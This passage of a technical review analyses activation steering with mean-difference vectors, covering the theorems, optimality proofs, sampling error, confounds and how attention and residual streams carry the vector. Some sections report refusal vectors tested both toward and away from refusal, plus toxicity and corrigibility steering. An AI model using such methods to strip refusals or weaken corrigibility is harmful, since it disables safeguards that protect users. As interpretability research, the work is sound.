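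Taimeskhanov and colleagues state the theorem as a formula with a hyperbolic tangent, which is a rescaled sigmoid. The sigmoid form adds no constraint by itself, because the formula uses a function of α in place of α, and any quantity between 0 and 1 is a sigmoid of its own log-odds. The theorem's main claim is that the gap for the target concept is positive and bounded. Because the gap never shrinks to zero, the target's log-odds should rise without limit, which conflicts at high strengths with the plateau that Xu and colleagues measured.

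### The dispute over off-target concepts

Park and colleagues proved that adding a concept's steering vector leaves the probability of independent concepts unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead find that the probabilities of off-target concepts change. If all of a concept's tokens have a lower M than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability only falls as α increases. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability goes to zero at both extremes of α. They write in their commentary that such concepts return to their unsteered probability, but the limit they prove is zero. In the nine-letter example, the Greek letters start at 5% after an uppercase context, rise to about 10.5% at strength 0.5, return to 5% at strength 1, and then fall toward zero.

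Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from the different assumptions and from their definition of a concept's probability. The definition seems to explain most of it. Park and colleagues consider two words that differ only in the off-target concept, such as "king" and its French equivalent "roi", and ask how likely each is given that the output is one of the two. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure a concept's share of all tokens. Both results can hold at once. If steering toward "female" multiplies the probabilities of "queen" and "reine" by four before softmax rescales them, the ratio between the two words stays the same, but the total probability of French words can still change.

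| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| king | 40% | 16% |
| queen | 10% | 16% |
| roi | 10% | 4% |
| reine | 40% | 64% |

Before and after steering toward female words, "reine" is four times as likely as "queen", and "king" is four times as likely as "roi". By Park and colleagues' measure, language hasn't changed. But the probability of a French word has grown from 50% to 68%, because the more likely French word, "reine", is female.

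The two groups also define concepts differently. In the simplified data, no token can belong to two concepts, so when one concept's share of the total probability rises, the share of at least one other must fall. Park and colleagues allow "reine" to be both French and female, and they define their vector so that it has no effect on independent concepts. A mean-difference vector may affect independent concepts, since the positive texts may differ from the negative ones in other ways too.

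Taimeskhanov and colleagues also suggest that the constancy in Park and colleagues' experiments could come from sampling, because a concept's probability can change while its words remain too rare to appear in sampled text. This explanation doesn't fit the experiments well, since Park and colleagues compared the log-odds of word pairs, which don't depend on sampling.

### The cost in prediction loss

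The third theorem gives the increase in the model's average loss (cross-entropy) for small α:

increase in loss ≈ ½ · (average variance of M) · α²

The variance of M is taken over the next tokens in one context, weighted by their unsteered probabilities, and then averaged over contexts. For the three tokens above, the variance is 0.61, so the predicted increase is 0.305α². At α = 0.1, the predicted increase is 0.00305 and the exact one is 0.00309.

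Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". The loss has no term proportional to α, so its curve is flat at α = 0 and weak steering raises it very little. This may explain why moderate steering does so little harm, but the result is not specific to steering. The simplified model fits the data perfectly, so its loss is already at the minimum, and any small, smooth disturbance raises it by an amount proportional to the square of the disturbance, or less. A random vector would give the same formula, with its own scores in place of M. The proof that the term is missing uses only the perfect fit and none of the assumptions about concepts. A real model fits its data imperfectly, so a small term proportional to α should survive, and the lowest point of the curve could lie slightly to one side of zero.

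Only the coefficient is specific to mean differences. It predicts that a vector does more damage if its M varies widely among the tokens that were already likely, so one could rank vectors by expected damage before steering with them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues compare the coefficient with measured losses only in the simplified model. In real models they check the shape of the curve, but almost any account would predict a U shape around zero.

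Some of the increase in loss also comes from the intended effect of steering rather than from damage to the model. A model steered toward joy should predict ordinary web pages less well, because most web pages aren't joyful. In the simplified model, the same differences in M that make the target concept more likely also raise the loss, so steering can't have an effect without raising it.

### Tests on real models

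Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the three patterns on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves, to Qwen 3 8B. They used twelve concepts: seven traits or moods (such as joy, evil and depression), two behaviors (lying and sycophancy) and three topics (math, coding and medicine). Most of the reported results come from steering a middle layer.

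For single tokens, they fixed a prompt and followed the eight tokens that were most likely at a steering strength of 200. Most of these tokens' probabilities rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout, as the theorem predicts. This selection would miss a token that peaked early and vanished. The tokens themselves are better evidence than the shape of the curves. Steering toward "evil" made words like "murderous" and "terror" more likely, and steering toward "medical" did the same for "cardiovascular" and "clinical". The patterns persisted when they built the vectors from only ten positive and ten negative texts.

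To test whole concepts, each steered model generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, or 384 completions at every strength. Another language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether each completion expressed the concept. The theorem concerns the next token, so these judgments of whole passages don't measure the same quantity. The judge's instructions were also lenient, since any word linked to the concept counted, even in a sentence that made no sense.

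Most curves were roughly S-shaped, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the prediction only partially confirmed, "more often true than false". Concepts such as lying gave messier curves than joy did. Steering in early layers was erratic, and Llama 2 was less consistent than other models. At some steering strengths the most likely next token was a punctuation mark, so the output degenerated and the concept's share dropped.

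One deviation from the theorem came from the judge. When they steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured share rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Most of that rise disappeared after they rewrote the judge's instructions to include examples of what shouldn't count. They made this change only after seeing the mismatch, so the corrected result is weaker support for the theorem. In a separate check, three instruction-tuned judge models produced similar curves, while a small untuned model gave unreliable ones.

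In every model, the loss on web text was lowest near zero steering strength and rose in both directions. At large strengths the loss keeps growing in the simplified model, but the measured loss levels off because normalization in a real transformer makes the output settle on a distribution that no longer depends on the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues credit von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) with earlier measurements of both the S-shaped curve and the quadratic loss, in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*. That study also tested a concept that the theorem about target concepts can't account for, appropriateness, defined as answering harmless requests and refusing toxic ones. The study's vectors steered truthfulness reliably and humor only after extensive tuning, but they never produced appropriateness and instead changed the model's general willingness to comply.

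The reweighting formula may explain why, if we drop the assumption that every concept is a set of tokens. Von Rütte and colleagues paired both toxic and harmless prompts with a compliant answer and a refusal, so refusals should be about equally common among the appropriate and inappropriate examples, and M for a word like "Sorry" should be close to zero. Even with a larger M, one vector would shift the probability of "Sorry" in the same direction after every request, whereas appropriateness requires raising it after some requests and lowering it after others. Any behavior that requires different responses to different prompts should therefore be hard to produce with one vector.

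The most serious mismatch appears at intermediate layers. According to the formula, the tokens with the highest M should dominate under strong positive steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the dominant tokens matched the extreme values of M when they steered at the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers. A real model resembles the simplified one at the final layer because only normalization and the unembedding remain. At a middle layer, the added vector still has to pass through many non-linear blocks, which the derivation doesn't cover.

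*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* offers some evidence on middle layers. For 24 families of concepts, each with one specific correct answer token, the experimenters built a mean-difference vector at every layer, added it on prompts that had a different answer, and measured the change in the answer token's probability. Steering worked where applying the unembedding directly to that layer's activations could already decode the concept. It had no effect where the activations contained the concept in a form the unembedding couldn't decode. So applying the unembedding to the activations can help predict where steering will work in middle layers as well, at least for tasks where success means producing one particular token, which isn't the case for traits like sycophancy.

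When α is small, the reweighting should have the same form at any layer. A smooth network responds almost linearly to a small enough change, so each token's score shifts by α times some number, and its probability is multiplied by the exponential of that shift. But at a middle layer, that number depends on the prompt and on how the later blocks transform the vector. Training frequencies no longer determine it, as they do M in the simplified model, and finding it requires running the network.

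## The view that the mean difference is the best additive edit

Taimeskhanov and colleagues work out how adding a mean difference changes next-token probabilities, but they don't ask whether another vector would do better. Other researchers have treated the activations at one layer as two labeled groups of data points and looked for the best vector to add. The mean difference v = μ₊ − μ₋ is best by several definitions, but each proof relies on assumptions that don't always hold for real activations or in practice.

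### A vector that suits every plausible readout

Suppose the rest of the model detects a concept by applying a linear probe, w·h + b, to the activation h. An engineer who knew the weights w would add a vector pointing along w, because no other vector of the same length raises the probe's score as much. But w is usually unknown, and the labels may be slightly wrong, for instance if people labeled statements as true because of a common misconception. In a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Belrose asked which vector is the safest choice under these conditions.

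The proof assumes only that the model's readout is linear and predicts the labels with a lower average loss than a constant guess. The loss can be any convex function that falls as the score moves toward the correct label, such as cross-entropy.

1. Every readout that beats the constant guess has w·v > 0, so adding v raises its score.
2. Any weights with w·v > 0 can beat the constant guess, once someone rescales them and picks a suitable constant b.
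3. Among all directions, v has the best worst case over these readouts.

The argument for the first result starts from the assumption that w·v is zero or negative. The readout's average score is then no higher on the positive examples than on the negative ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each score with its class average can't increase the average loss. Moving both class averages to the overall average can't increase it either, since this never lowers the score of a positive example or raises that of a negative one. Every example now has the same score, so the original readout did no better than a constant guess.

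The third result comes from comparing v with any other direction u, both scaled to length 1. The weights w = v − u have a positive product with v and a negative product with u. By the second result, some readout with weights w, suitably rescaled, beats the constant guess, and adding u lowers its score. The mean difference is therefore the only direction that never lowers the score of a plausible readout.

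This guarantee covers only the sign of the effect. A readout can beat the constant guess even when w·v is tiny, so the theorem sets no minimum on the size of the effect. It also doesn't specify a steering strength.

### The best direction for reading and the best for writing

In a small example, each activation has two numbers, and the mean difference v between two equally common classes is (1, 1). Within each class, the numbers are normally distributed and uncorrelated, with variances 9 and 1. The best linear classifier has weights Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix within a class. Here, that divides each entry of v by the variance of the corresponding number, giving (1/9, 1). The first number gets much less weight because it is noisier.

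The weights (1/9, 1) lie about 39 degrees away from the mean difference, (1, 1). They are better for reading the concept, classifying 70% of activations correctly, against 62% for a probe that uses (1, 1) as its weights. But only adding (1, 1) moves the average negative activation onto the average positive one, so no multiple of (1/9, 1) can do it.

Which of the two vectors steers better depends on the model's own readout of the concept. The table compares them for three possible readouts, with both vectors scaled to length 1.

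| Readout weights | Accuracy as a classifier | Change in score from adding the mean difference | Change in score from adding the classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/9, 1) | 70% | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| (1, 0) | 57% | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| (1, −0.5) | 53% | 0.35 | −0.39 |

If the model uses the best possible readout, the classifier's weights are the better vector to add. If the model relies on the first number, adding those weights does almost nothing, and for the last readout it pushes the wrong way. The mean difference works in all three cases, so it is the safer choice when researchers don't know which readout the model uses. The argument for it weakens as they learn more about how the model uses its activations.

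### Erasing a concept

The mean difference plays the same role in concept erasure, which means editing activations so that no linear classifier can detect a concept in them. Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that an edit achieves this if and only if it makes the averages of the two classes equal. Their method, LEACE, does this with the smallest average squared change to the activations of any affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant vector).

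For a concept that is either present or absent, the LEACE formula simplifies to scoring each activation with the weights of the best linear classifier, then subtracting the mean difference multiplied by that score. In the example above, an activation that lies (3, 1) away from the overall average scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Subtracting 1.2 × (1, 1) leaves (1.8, −0.2).

A second EleutherAI post proves that when each activation's class is known and the two classes are equally common, the smallest erasing edit adds half of v to every negative activation and subtracts half of v from every positive one. This holds for every way of measuring squared length, including those that stretch some directions more than others, so the result avoids the objection of Yao and colleagues that a method may depend on the model's arbitrary choice of coordinates.

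Erasure differs from steering, however. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from other text might produce more toxic text. They want to move the activations of one class to where those of the other are, and leave the other class unchanged.

### The smallest edit that matches the averages

Singh and colleagues consider every affine map that changes only the activations of the source class, such as toxic text. Among the maps that give the two classes the same average, they look for the one with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. The solution is to add v to every activation in the source class. People were already doing this, but Singh and colleagues note that it lacked a theoretical justification.

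To move the source class's average by v, the individual changes must average v. Given that average, their mean squared length is smallest when they are all identical, so the best edit adds v to every member of the class. The proof doesn't assume the edit is affine, so no non-linear edit could do better by this measure.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) derives the same vector from contrastive pairs. Im and Li look for the single vector that, when added to the negative activation of each pair, gives the smallest average squared distance to the positive one. That vector is the mean of the individual differences. The remaining error measures how much the individual differences vary, which other researchers use to predict where steering will fail. The optimum is v at strength 1, but Im and Li chose among six strengths from 0.5 to 3 in their experiments,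 which suggests that they didn't expect the theorem to identify the best strength in practice.

The table uses the two-number example to compare four edits that all give the two classes the same average. The costs are calculated from the formulas.

| Edit | Requires knowing the class of each input | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each activation's component along v | No | 5.5 |
| LEACE | No | 2.3 |
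| Add v to the negative class only | Yes | 1.0 |
| Move each class by half of v toward the other | Yes | 0.5 |

The two edits that change the activations least both shift them by a fixed vector, but they require knowing the input's class. People who steer a model typically add the vector to every input, including those on which the model would have shown the behavior anyway. Im and Li found that on multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points for all seven behaviors they tried. It still gave the best results over all questions, because the gains on the other questions were larger. The theorems don't cover inputs that don't need steering, and adding the vector moves these inputs as far past the positive average as it moves the others toward it.

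Removing the component along v changes the activations more than any other edit in the table, and it is common in practice. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that it coincides with LEACE if the activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix, meaning that every direction varies equally and independently. They prove a similar result for subtracting the component twice, which reflects the activation and is meant to turn a concept into its opposite. In the example, the removal changes the activations more than twice as much as LEACE does because the variances are unequal.

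Gaintseva and colleagues' own method, MidSteer, replaces one concept with another. It is the affine map that changes activations least while making them relate statistically to the source concept as they previously did to the target concept. They tested it by replacing toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At the highest strength, the measured toxicity of the model's continuations fell from 0.371 to 0.281, and helpfulness stayed at 0.117. Reflection at the same setting left toxicity at 0.380 and cut helpfulness to 0.029. It also lowered the score for unrelated concepts, such as mathematics and creativity, from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10.

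These results favor maps that take the covariance into account, but they don't show that adding a mean difference is worse, because Gaintseva and colleagues compared MidSteer with reflection, not with a constant shift. The toxicity figures also come from strengths of 3 and 5, while the theorem's optimum is 1. MidSteer also needs more data, and Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 samples for each pair of concepts and 50,000 for the covariance matrix.

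### When matching the averages isn't enough

Two groups of activations can have the same average and still be very different. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics, gives a stricter standard than matching averages. Its solution is the map that makes the whole negative distribution match the positive one while moving the points as little as possible.

For two Gaussian distributions with means μ₋ and μ₊, the optimal transport map from the first to the second is T(h) = μ₊ + A(h − μ₋), where the matrix A transforms the first covariance into the second. If the covariances are equal, the map reduces to adding v = μ₊ − μ₋. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to describe what mean-difference steering assumes. If the covariances differ, adding a constant vector cannot turn one distribution into the other, because it leaves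 the covariance unchanged.

Suppose the first number has variance 9 in the negative class but variance 1 in the positive class. A negative activation 6 above its class average is two standard deviations from it. After the shift, the activation would still be 6 above the positive average, which is six standard deviations for the positive class and far outside its usual range. The optimal map divides the distance by 3 and puts the activation 2 above the positive average.

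Singh and colleagues derived the same formula by requiring both the averages and the covariances of the two classes to match. They report that their two affine edits reduced gender and dialect bias in classifiers and toxicity in generated text. For text generation, they changed only the last hidden activation at each step.

Abdullaev and colleagues argue that a bell shape is the wrong description of the activations. When they clustered the activations for harmful instructions, the clusters corresponded to meaningful categories. One average per class can hide this structure. For example, if the negative activations form equal-sized clusters at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the positive ones form equal-sized clusters at (0, 2) and (10, −2), the mean difference is zero and steering with it does nothing. Yet shifting the first negative cluster up by 2 and the second down by 2 would move each onto a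 positive cluster.

Their method divides each class into clusters, uses optimal transport to match negative clusters to positive ones, and computes the shifts between the averages of matched clusters. It then adds a weighted average of these shifts to each new activation, with nearby clusters counting more. They report that this steers models with 3 to 32 billion parameters more effectively than a single vector. Each shift is still a mean difference, but a local one computed from fewer examples, so it will be noisier than the overall mean difference.

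In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) judge a steering direction by how short a step along it takes an activation across the boundary between the classes. The best direction is therefore perpendicular to the boundary. They prove that the mean difference points that way under two assumptions about the activations that the model's fine-tuning data produce. First, the positive and negative activations together form a single elliptical cloud, in which the density depends only on the distance from the center, measured relative to the cloud's spread in each direction. Second, a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the ellipse's principal axes separates the classes perfectly.

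The proof uses symmetry. An activation's position relative to the center of the cloud has a component along each principal axis. Flipping the sign of any component except the one perpendicular to the boundary gives a point with the same density and the same class. These components therefore cancel in the class averages, leaving only the component perpendicular to the boundary.

The assumption about the axis seems demanding, although Bodin and colleagues call it mild because the axis needn't be one along which the activations vary a lot. A space with 4,096 dimensions has infinitely many directions, but a typical ellipse in it has only 4,096 principal axes, and the concept has to line up exactly with one of them. The classes also can't overlap or form separate clusters, which conflicts with what Abdullaev and colleagues found. The two-number example doesn't meet the conditions, and a step along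 its mean difference has to be 28% longer than the shortest step that crosses the best boundary.

The experiments don't support the fine-tuning explanation either. Bodin and colleagues built refusal vectors from seven safety datasets, three of which had been used to fine-tune the open model Tülu-3-8B. They scored each vector by the share of prompts on which at least one tested strength produced the desired response, averaged over steering toward and away from refusal. On Tülu, vectors from those three datasets averaged 0.07 higher than vectors from the other four. But they averaged 0.09 higher on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't known to have trained on any of the three. These datasets seem to produce better refusal vectors for some other reason, and Bodin and colleagues also conclude that they are useful beyond the model that trained on them.

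### The mean difference against its rivals

The theorems each define "best" by a distance between activations, so they don't show whether the mean difference also changes behavior the most. Im and Li tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model by comparing the mean difference with three other vectors built from the same contrastive pairs and added at the same layer.

Two of the alternatives come from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. Im and Li applied it to the differences within pairs and also to the activations themselves. It can miss a concept that produces a constant shift. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the differences wouldn't vary, and the method would find no direction in them. In Im and Li's data on corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), the positive and negative activations differed along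 a direction nearly perpendicular to the one principal component analysis found. The last alternative is the weight vector of a trained classifier.

The table averages Im and Li's results over seven behaviors. For free-form answers, GPT-4 rated how well each response fit the behavior on a scale of 1 to 10, and the table shows the difference in ratings between steering strengths 1 and −1.

| Steering vector | Probability of the target answer (multiple choice) | Gap in ratings (free-form answers) |
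|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 71% | 1.1 |
| Principal component of the differences | 53% | −0.1 |
| Principal component of the activations | 53% | 0.2 |
| Classifier weights | 56% | 1.7 |

In the multiple-choice test, the mean difference did best for every behavior, which Im and Li say matches their theorem. But the classifier's vector, which had a similar direction, may have done worse because it was too short. Im and Li scaled the classifier's weights to a much shorter length than the mean difference and allowed strengths only up to 3. With free-form answers, the mean difference did best for four of the seven behaviors, but the classifier had a higher average because it did far better on corrigibility, with a gap of 7.6 against 2.3. The results are strong evidence against principal components as steering vectors and weak evidence about classifiers.

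### How many examples the estimate needs

These theorems concern the true class averages, but researchers have only estimates from a sample. If the positive and negative texts are unrelated, the expected squared error of the estimated mean difference is 2/n times the total variance within a class, where n is the number of examples per class. In the two-number example, the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. With ten examples per class, the expected squared error is 2 × 10/10 = 2, equal to the squared length of the true difference, 1² + 1² = 2. With a hundred examples per class, the expected squared error is 0.2.

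Contrastive pairs reduce the error because the two texts share much of their variation, which cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. If the two activations in each pair had a correlation of 0.9, ten pairs would do as well as a hundred unrelated examples per class.

Bodin and colleagues provide some evidence of how large the error is in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Vectors built from 128 random refusals and 128 random compliant answers had a cosine of 0.972 with the vector built from the whole pool of several thousand examples of each. That corresponds to a squared error of about 6% of the vector's squared length. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten examples of each kind would give about 75%.

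A vector that noisy can still steer, which may help explain why Taimeskhanov and colleagues got similar results with only ten texts per side. If the noise is as long as the signal but spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction is typically 1/64 as long as the signal, so it hardly affects a given readout. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and readouts along the high-variance directions would be noisier.

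The mean difference also has an advantage over the classifier weights Σ⁻¹v when samples are limited. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, calculating these weights requires estimating a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, while the mean difference has only 4,096. Even if the classifier weights would be better with Σ known exactly, they can easily be worse when Σ is estimated from a few hundred texts.

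### What else the average picks up

More data won't remove a systematic difference between the positive and negative examples. The mean difference contains everything that distinguishes the two sets on average, including topic, wording, length, answer format and the token position where researchers recorded the activation. If option A were the desired answer to every multiple-choice question, the vector would partly encode the letter A. Researchers can prevent this by varying which letter is the desired answer, but some confounds are part of the data's design. Refusal datasets usually pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, so their mean difference mixes refusal with the harmfulness of the request.

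The EleutherAI theorem guarantees that adding the mean difference affects every linear readout that predicts the labels better than a constant guess. This protects against mislabeled data, but it also guarantees side effects on readouts of other properties correlated with the labels. For example, if refusals are shorter than other answers, a linear readout of length predicts the labels too, so adding the mean difference will shift it.

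In an extreme case, Bodin and colleagues selected the 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that scored highest on an estimate of whether a model trained on a text. One dataset supplied 41 of the refusals but only 5 of the compliant answers, while another supplied 29 refusals and 74 compliant answers, so the mean-difference vector also reflected differences between the two datasets. Its cosine with the vector from the whole pool was only 0.646. Its steering score was 0.489, while vectors from random selections of the same size averaged 0.943. It also produced degenerate output on 41% of the prompts at some strength.

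They also derive how much mismatched examples bias a class average. If a share π of the examples resembles the model's own fine-tuning data and the activations of the rest are off by μ_ε on average, the class average is off by (1 − π)μ_ε. Collecting more examples with the same mix doesn't reduce this bias.

The choice of text and token position matters even when the concept labels are perfect. *Where Steering Signals Come From* compares sources of activations on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which were steered to mention a particular thing, adopt a persona or style, refuse, or produce readable nonsense. Vectors built from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior steered successfully 48% of the time, averaged over the models and several ways of building the vector. The success rate was 20% when activations were averaged over the tokens of an answer that displayed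 the behavior, and 43% when they were averaged over the prompt and answer together.

If the strongest vectors come from points where the model is about to produce the behavior, a cheerful answer should also contain some of those points, because the model has to keep the style going. To test this, the researchers removed the component of each answer-based vector that lay along a direction computed from prompts that stopped just before the behavior. The success rate of vectors computed from the prompt and answer together fell from 53% to 33% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8 and 22 percentage points in the other two models.

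Even these activations encode a lot of irrelevant information. One prompt for the concept "dog" contains an instruction, some examples and a final question, then ends with a half-finished answer, "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at that point also encodes the question, the chat format and the unfinished sentence. When the researchers recorded the activation again with only the final question and the half-finished answer in the prompt, its cosine similarity with the original was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model.

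They then subtracted the second activation from the first, a step they call tail subtraction. The table shows the success rates for vectors built by averaging.

| Model | Average of positive activations | Minus ordinary negative examples | Minus matched half-finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 29% | 60% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 35% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 58% | 73% |

Tail subtraction is a mean difference whose negative examples match the positive ones in everything except the instruction and demonstrations. The gains are large, but each figure is the best result over many combinations of layers and strengths, so someone who had to choose a setting in advance would probably see lower numbers. A theorem that the difference between two class averages is optimal doesn't help to choose the classes, and in these experiments that choice changed the success rate by at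 least 14 percentage points for every model.

### One layer at a time

The theorems describe activations at the layer where someone adds the vector, not what later layers do with them. The EleutherAI theorem assumes a linear readout, but the later layers are non-linear. Equal class averages stop linear classifiers from detecting a concept, but as Singh and colleagues note, a non-linear classifier may still find it. In preliminary experiments for EleutherAI, neural networks often detected the concept better when trained on activations after the label-based erasing edit than on the original activations, because the edit itself depended on the label.

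The smallest edit also isn't necessarily the least harmful. These proofs measure an edit's size as the squared distance it moves activations, but later layers may amplify a small shift in one direction and be unaffected by a large shift in another. Making the positive and negative distributions identical would avoid this problem only if they matched jointly across all token positions, because attention in later layers combines information from many tokens. Matching averages at one position is a much weaker condition.

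The theorems also apply equally at every layer, because two sets of activations always have a mean difference. But Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually works at only one or a few layers. The statistical properties of the mean difference at a single layer can't explain this without an account of what the remaining layers do with the added vector.

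## The view that the transformer's architecture carries the vector through

The layers after the one where the vector is added were trained on ordinary activations, and much of what they compute is non-linear, so they could distort a constant shift. The architectural explanation is that two parts of a transformer pass a constant vector on more or less intact, namely the residual stream, which only adds, and the value side of attention, which takes a weighted average.

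### What the residual stream preserves

Because blocks only add to the activation, adding αv at some layer gives, at the end of the network,

steered activation = unsteered activation + αv + changes in the outputs of later blocks

The αv term is exact, whatever the later blocks do, but nothing in the equation keeps the last term small.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) measured how the whole shift changes as it passes through the network. They trained each vector with reinforcement learning to make the model solve more math problems, rather than computing a mean difference. They added one vector at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared each token's shift with the average shift over all tokens. One layer later, the cosine between the two was at least 0.8. It fell gradually to about 0.3 at its lowest, then rose again at the last layer. Unrelated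 shifts would have given a cosine close to zero. Later blocks therefore make the shift partly specific to each token, but a common direction remains.

Vectors added at different layers also produced similar average shifts by the end of the model, with a cosine of at least 0.75 between any two layers other than the last. But by the time the shift from an early vector reached a distant layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there, so an early vector doesn't simply turn into the later one.

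### What attention does with a constant vector

An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices for computing queries, keys and values. If we ignore normalization for now, a token with query q gives token i the score q·kᵢ within one head, where kᵢ is token i's key. (Real models also divide the score by a constant.) Softmax turns the scores into weights aᵢ that sum to one, and the head outputs Σ aᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is token i's value.

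An attention head multiplies activations by three matrices to get its queries, keys and values. Adding αv to the activation at every position therefore adds αv_q to every query, αv_k to every key and αv_c to every value, where v_q, v_k and v_c are v multiplied by the corresponding matrices. If v is a mean difference of activations, v_q, v_k and v_c are the mean differences of the queries, keys and values.

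1. The new score of token i is (q + αv_q)·(kᵢ + αv_k) = q·kᵢ + αv_q·kᵢ + αq·v_k + α²v_q·v_k.
2. The last two terms are the same for every token i, and softmax ignores a constant added to all the scores. The change to the keys therefore cancels.
3. The term αv_q·kᵢ comes from the change to the queries and differs from token to token. It is the only term that can redirect attention.
4. With new weights a′ᵢ, the output is Σ a′ᵢ(cᵢ + αv_c) = Σ a′ᵢcᵢ + αv_c, because the weights sum to one. The change to the values passes through whole, whatever the attention pattern.

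Suppose a token attends to two tokens with scores of 1 and 0, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the change to the keys adds 2 to both scores, the weights stay the same. If the change to the queries adds 0.5 to the first score only, the weights become 0.82 and 0.18.

If the two values are single numbers, 10 and 20, the unsteered output is 12.7. Adding 3 to both values raises the output to 15.7 under the original weights and to 14.8 under the redirected weights. The full 3 reaches the output in both cases, and the redirected attention lowers the output by 0.9.

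*DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2025) proves these results and derives how much steering shifts attention. Steering multiplies the ratio of token i's attention weight to token j's by exp(αv_q·(kᵢ − kⱼ)), again leaving out the constant divisor. In the example, the ratio rises from 2.7 to 4.5, a factor of e^0.5. The ratio changes only if the two tokens' keys differ along v_q.

### Where the derivation stops being exact

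The extra terms from the keys cancel only if every token receives the vector. Contrastive activation addition adds it only after the user's prompt, so these terms apply only to the response tokens, and attention shifts between the prompt and the response. The values' contribution to the change in output is also scaled by the total attention weight on steered tokens. In the example, steering only the first token would raise the output by 0.73 × 3 = 2.2 instead of 3 if the weights stayed the same.

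Normalization causes a similar problem, because it divides each token's activation by its size. The vector then reaches the keys and values with a different length at each token, so the change to the keys no longer cancels exactly. The change to the values keeps its direction, but its length depends on the input, as Cheng and colleagues show in a version of the derivation that includes normalization. The division also shrinks the original activation, which matters most at large α.

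Normalization can also weaken a vector's effect. Sinii and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14% on six math benchmarks without steering. Vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 raised that average to only about 21%, compared with 36% for layer 22 and 38% for layer 25. A vector trained to act just after the normalization at the start of layer 25 recovered most of the missing performance.

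The way many current models, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, encode word order adds another complication. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Torop and colleagues leave out these rotations and write that their argument extends to them with minor modifications. That holds for a vector added to the keys after the rotation. But if someone adds the vector to the residual stream, the model rotates the resulting change to the keys too, so its effect on an attention score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the change to the keys is (0.5, 0). The change adds 0.5 to the score a token gives itself, but nothing to the score of a token whose key the model has rotated by a right angle relative to the query. The model doesn't rotate values, so the rotations don't affect the change to them.

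Feed-forward blocks have no comparable rule. For small α, adding αv to a block's input changes its output by roughly αv multiplied by a matrix that depends on the token's activation. The same vector can therefore have different effects on different tokens, and we can't determine from the algebra whether those effects are useful.

### Tracing the effect through three models

Cheng and colleagues studied how much these complications matter for one behavior, refusal, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added a mean-difference vector at every token position and treated each model as a network of connections, each running from the output of one attention head or feed-forward block to the input of a later component. They scored each connection by how far it moves the next-token prediction from the unsteered model's choice toward the steered model's choice. They estimated these scores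 from gradients because testing every connection separately would take too long.

They then kept the highest-scoring connections, reset all the others to their unsteered values, and measured how much of the steering effect remained. To recover 85% of it, they needed 900 of the 8,790 connections in Gemma (10%), 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama (11%) and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen (8%). The connections outside this set recovered almost none of the effect, and random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%. Vectors built by other methods used largely the same connections.

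Of the most important connections in these models, 50 to 56% lead into feed-forward blocks, 16 to 32% into values, 8 to 34% directly into the unembedding, and less than 2% into keys. At most 6% lead into queries, although queries receive 46 to 65% of all connections. Most of the important connections start at a head or a feed-forward block rather than at the added vector. This suggests that much of the effect comes from what later blocks compute in response to the vector.

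In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues removed one route at a time and measured how often steering still worked. To freeze the attention patterns, they ran the model without steering at each step, saved its attention weights, and used those weights in the steered run. They froze the values in the same way. They also subtracted the vector from the input each head uses to compute its values, which removed only the vector's direct contribution to them, and did the same for the feed-forward blocks.

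| What they removed | Average loss | Range over three models and two test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to attention patterns | 8.83 | 3 to 15 |
| All changes to values | 64.00 | 47 to 96 |
| Direct effect of the vector on values | 47.00 | 17 to 86 |
| Direct effect of the vector on feed-forward blocks | 45.17 | 23 to 76 |

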